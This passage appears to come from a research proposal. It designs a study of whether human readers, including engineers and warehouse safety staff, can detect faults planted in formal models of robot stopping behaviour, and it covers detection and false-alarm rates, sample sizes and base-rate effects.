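The two kinds of counterexample, recorded stops and a verifier's runs, need separate groups because only a recorded stop can show a slide on a wet floor when the model doesn't represent the floor. A verifier may still help a reader notice a wrong merge, for instance by showing a long stop that the reader recognizes as typical of damp concrete, but only if the model allows such a stop.

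The main outcome would be the detection rate, the share of planted faults that readers identify correctly. The researchers would also need to measure the false-alarm rate on intact models, because a reader who reports a missing floor every time would catch every real case. Recording confidence would show whether these readers are overconfident, as the formal-methods experts in the STL study were.

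If each reader judged one faulty model, detecting a rise from 30% to 50% would take about 93 readers per group, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Giving each reader several models would reduce that number, but not proportionally, because one person's answers tend to be alike. The readers should include warehouse safety staff as well as engineers, because the safety staff may know more about warehouse floors and less about notation.

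Readers who expect half of the models to be faulty will look harder for faults than an auditor whose models nearly always pass. The detection rate would therefore probably be higher than in practice, so a second version of the study could hide one fault among 20 models. The same materials could test the auditing tools that ARIA wants to build. Researchers would have to write new models for each round, because the published ones might be in a language model's training data.
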